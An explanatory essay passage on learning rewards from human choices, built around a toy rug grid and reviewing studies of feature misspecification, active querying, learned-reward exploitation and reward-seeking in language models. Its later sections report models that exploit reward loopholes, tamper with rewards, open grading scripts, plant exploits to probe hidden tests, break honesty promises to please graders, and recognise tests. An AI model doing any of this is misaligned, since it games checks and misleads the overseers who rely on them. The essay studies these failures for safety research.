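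Then the cat moves to the centre cell. The direct route now returns 8, while the detour passes through the centre and returns 1. The learner still takes the detour, so its regret is 7, more than twice what user B loses when a learner crosses the rug. More demonstrations with the cat on the rug would not have helped, because the learner can adjust only the weight for the rug.

A designer can reproduce this fault by making the simulated user care about a feature that the learner lacks, such as the cat, and moving it between episodes. C's choices then look inconsistent, and the test checks whether the learner detects that no value of w explains them or models them as careless mistakes. But the designer has to think of a feature before leaving it out, so a grid can't reveal things real users care about that the designer never thought of.

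Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a milder problem. The robot's candidate features include everything relevant, but the user has taught some of them badly. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife through a kitchen may steer well clear of the stove but pay less attention to the people. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own β in the Boltzmann rule. A feature with β = 0 has no influence on the user's behaviour, however much the user cares about it.

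Suppose user B is distracted while demonstrating and crosses the rug three times. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for A and B, and assumes the user was paying attention, now rates A about 6,400 times as likely as B. If B then concentrates and compares the two routes, each answer of "detour" favours B by a factor of only eight, so it takes five such answers to make B the more likely user. A learner that correctly treated the demonstrations as uninformative about the rug would have kept both probabilities at 0.50, and one "detour" answer would have raised B's to 0.89.

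Merker and colleagues build such a learner. It uses the variance in the demonstrations to detect which features the user taught poorly, discards what the demonstrations suggested about those features and keeps the rest. It also assumes a weight near zero for any feature that a language model labels irrelevant. Then it asks the questions that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, and these mainly concern the poorly taught features.

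The test used a simulated robot arm that carried a utensil or a cup of coffee past four relevant features and four distracting objects. The score was the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learner rated highest, rescaled by the range of rewards in the test set. After 10 demonstrations and 5 questions, the new learner scored 13.0% higher than the standard one, averaged over 20 settings in which the user neglected one or two features. After 10 questions, the lead was 11.3%. The largest lead in any setting was 30.8%, after 4 questions. When the new learner wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded correct information and started out worse.

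A small grid could easily include a distracted user like this. But the method would not help user C, because the cat would have to be on the list of candidate features.

### People in place of the simulated user

The robot could also explain its questions by naming the feature it was unsure about and asking the user to focus on it. Explanations helped with real people, but with simulated users they lowered the standard learner's final score in both scenes, whether the user had neglected one feature or two.

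Twelve participants answered questions about the coffee task under four conditions: the standard or the new learner, each with and without explanations. After 10 questions per task, the new learner and the explanations each improved the score (p < 0.001 for both), and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The effects were very large: partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.92 for the learner and 0.87 for the explanations. However, the researchers specified which feature the teaching had neglected, which ruled out the misdiagnoses that the learner sometimes made in simulation.

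The disagreement probably comes from how the simulated user answers. It weighs all the features correctly without help, so an explanation can only make it ignore some of them. People find it harder to keep four objectives in mind. The participants found explained questions easier to answer and reported a lower workload, but their overall rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors".

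Simulated and real users also differed in the experiments in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The method chooses both the question and the environment in which to ask it. It samples several possible rewards, computes the best trajectory for each, and searches for the layout in which the user's answer would be most informative. To distinguish a user with w = −3 from one with w = −5, it would choose a rug grid with the centre walled off over the ordinary one, where both users take the detour.

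In one task, a delivery robot chose a route through streets with different surfaces. Tung and colleagues solved this tabular problem by value iteration. With simulated users, a rival method that showed random trajectories in random environments did no worse than CRED on this task. Then 25 people used each method, answering six questions in the street task and six in a task where a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table.

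| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Trajectories based on the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with intended reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with intended reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The random method now did worse than CRED in the street task. It appeared to trail by a similar amount in the table task, but that difference was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues note that the random trajectories did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret. A simulated user can compare aimless routes as easily as sensible ones. The number of questions may also have mattered, since CRED needed about 16 to converge in the street simulation and the participants answered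 only six.

A person can also replace the simulated user in a small grid. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, recruited 308 people and analysed the results of 280. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava. They knew that a blue ball scored 4, a green ball 2, a red ball −2, lava −3 and each step −0.1. In each of five rounds they corrected the agent's moves, and a program replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several pre-trained alternatives best matched the corrections.

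The updated policy could be worse than the original. One group was only notified of the update, which took effect automatically. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. Depending on the group, the two policies were shown on the board where participants had given their corrections, a random board, or the board where the policies' scores differed most.

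When an update did not improve the average score over 18 boards, participants who saw the original board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw the board with the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. However, participants who saw the original board were better at recognising updates that had helped on that board (89.8% against 77.7%). The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking people whether a demonstration was helpful would not have revealed the problem.

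In the rug grid, for example, if user B's corrections move the learner's estimate to w = −3, a replay in the same grid shows a perfect detour, and only a replay with the centre walled off shows the agent still crossing the rug. Solomon and colleagues could pick the most revealing board because they knew the true reward. A system serving a real user would need another criterion, such as how differently the two policies behave on each board.

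In all three studies, the researchers told participants what to want. This let them score the answers, but it meant the studies tested whether people could convey or apply a given reward, not whether a method could discover what they themselves wanted. The scoring was also stricter than the instructions. Tung and colleagues asked people to avoid asphalt and mentioned that grass might use more energy, then compared the inferred reward with exact weights of −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. A participant who understood the instructions but thought that grass hardly mattered would have lowered the correlation. When people judge by their own wishes, as in the study of context by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, researchers have to rely on ratings instead.

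### Exploiting errors in a learned reward

An agent that maximises a learned reward favours options that the reward overrates, and with more options to choose from, it can find larger errors. Suppose all the options are equally good, and the learned reward misjudges each by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 36 options, the number of entries in the rug grid's table of cells and moves, the learned reward overrates the option the agent chooses by about 2.1 on average. With a million options, the average is about 4.9.

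A language model has far more to choose from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, it has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 fragments. The formula doesn't carry over directly, because the errors in the rewards for similar replies are not independent. Still, nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of those replies.

In a table of a few dozen states, by contrast, a researcher can collect data on every entry and print the result. Errors also do limited damage. If the learner has only w to estimate, an error matters in the rug grid only when it puts w on the wrong side of −2, and user B then loses 3.

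A modified grid can reproduce part of this fault. In the 20×20 grid of McKinney and colleagues, an exact solver went straight to the cells that a neural network had overrated. But the designers could look up every cell to see what had gone wrong, and they could have listed in advance any exploit an agent might find in a grid that small.

Language models do find such exploits. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four kinds of game with a built-in loophole, including one with a proxy for the real objective and one that lets the model tamper with its reward. Models trained on these games by reinforcement learning often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

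*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in less artificial settings. Partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 opened the grading script or searched for it in up to a third of runs on some tests. The paper also cites an evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

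In these cases the flaw was in a task or a test program, not in a reward that a learner had estimated from people's choices. The cases are good evidence that a capable agent will exploit a gap between the score and the intended goal, but they don't show how often learned rewards contain such gaps or how large the gaps are.

### Learners that model their grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking. A model hacks its reward if it earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model that considers hard-coding the answers to a program's tests, and refrains only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward even though it behaves as intended.

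A tabular agent that moves back and forth over one arrow in the boat race grid is hacking its reward, but it can't seek reward in Meinke's sense. Its table has an entry for each cell and move but none for the program that computes the score.

Even if an agent could seek reward, its behaviour in a fixed grid would not show it. Suppose one agent wants to please user B and another wants a high score from the scoring program. If the program uses B's true reward, both agents take the detour. Walling off the centre showed the difference between user B and a learner that had inferred −3, but it doesn't separate these two agents, because the program still scores every route as B would. To separate them, the designer has to make the program's reward differ from B's, and the agents have to know about the difference. If the program began to reward crossing the rug while B still disliked it, the agent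 that wants to please B would take the detour and the other would cross.

A similar ambiguity affects goals that don't involve a grader, since several goals can produce the same behaviour in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 task sequences and observed them in over 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features drove how the agents' behaviour generalised.

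Højmark and colleagues created the necessary disagreement by changing what language models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented blog posts, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one option while another authority, such as the users or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The documents describe these preferences but not how AI models respond, so the copies can't just imitate an example.

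The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like double quotes might conclude that users like them too. It would then use them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. For any option f, such as using double quotes, they measure

gap = logit P(f when the grader wants f) − logit P(f when the other authority wants f)

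where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), and in each case the opposing side wants the alternative. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the measure, they trained three models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and on short programming tasks it identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. On 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices of style, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. Another task had more at stake, because the model could complete it only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

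| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the rounded percentages. The late version mostly did what the grader rewarded, which in each case was the opposite of what the company's leadership wanted. The differences between the percentages are more informative than the individual values. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent.

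Training a model to exploit faulty tests had a similar effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, it increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the findings about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers.

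Researchers have also begun to ask which kinds of training favour reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They argue that measuring these pressures gives researchers a shared way to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and they check the framework on several training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

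Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes in the rug grid. A habit of going up at the start can earn a reward in every episode, and so can a general strategy of working out what the scoring program rewards. If the 1,000 episodes are spread evenly over 100 different grids, a habit that works in only one grid can earn a reward in just 10 episodes, while the general strategy can still earn one in all 1,000. Varying the layouts is a good remedy for a learner that has memorised one grid, but it may encourage an agent that can reason about its grader to use the general strategy, a fault that the grids can't detect.

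A text version of the rug grid could be the final step of a test like that of Højmark and colleagues. The designer would first have to convince the model that graders reward crossing rugs but users hate it, and the grid would then provide only a choice between two routes.

### Gaming the test

A learner can easily score well on a small benchmark without inferring anything. For example, a learner could look only at the user's first move, and report w = −5 if the user goes up and w = 0 if the user goes right. When users A and B never err, this learner has zero regret for both of them, in the ordinary rug grid and with the centre walled off. Testing it on a user with w = −3 reveals the fault, because it reports −5 for this user too and has a regret of 1 in the walled grid.

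Designers can produce such a learner by accident if they adjust a method until it does well on the same few tasks. This is less likely if they draw the weights and layouts at random and hold some back for a final test.

Small benchmarks also tend to leave out inconsistent human preferences. Someone might prefer the direct route to the detour, the detour to the long way through the top row, and the long way to the direct route. No assignment of returns fits all three preferences. A designer could easily program a simulated user with these preferences, but would then have no true reward from which to compute regret. The difficulty is more philosophical than technical, because people don't agree on what a learner should do with conflicting preferences. A larger environment might reveal more of these conflicts, but it would not settle how to handle them.

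Defenders of small grids usually reply to these objections that a narrow test, like a unit test, is meant to find known faults, not to certify a method. Failures in richer environments are also harder to trace to their causes, and those environments cost too much to run for researchers with small budgets.

This is a good defence of the grids as diagnostic tools, but it does not justify offering a high grid score as evidence that a method is ready to use with people. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know it is being tested, which is true of any tabular learner but not of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied. When they stated the grader's and the users' preferences in the prompt, two models gave the answer that a well-behaved model would give, one because it expected graders to reward siding with the users and the other because it treated the grader's stated preference as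 a trap.
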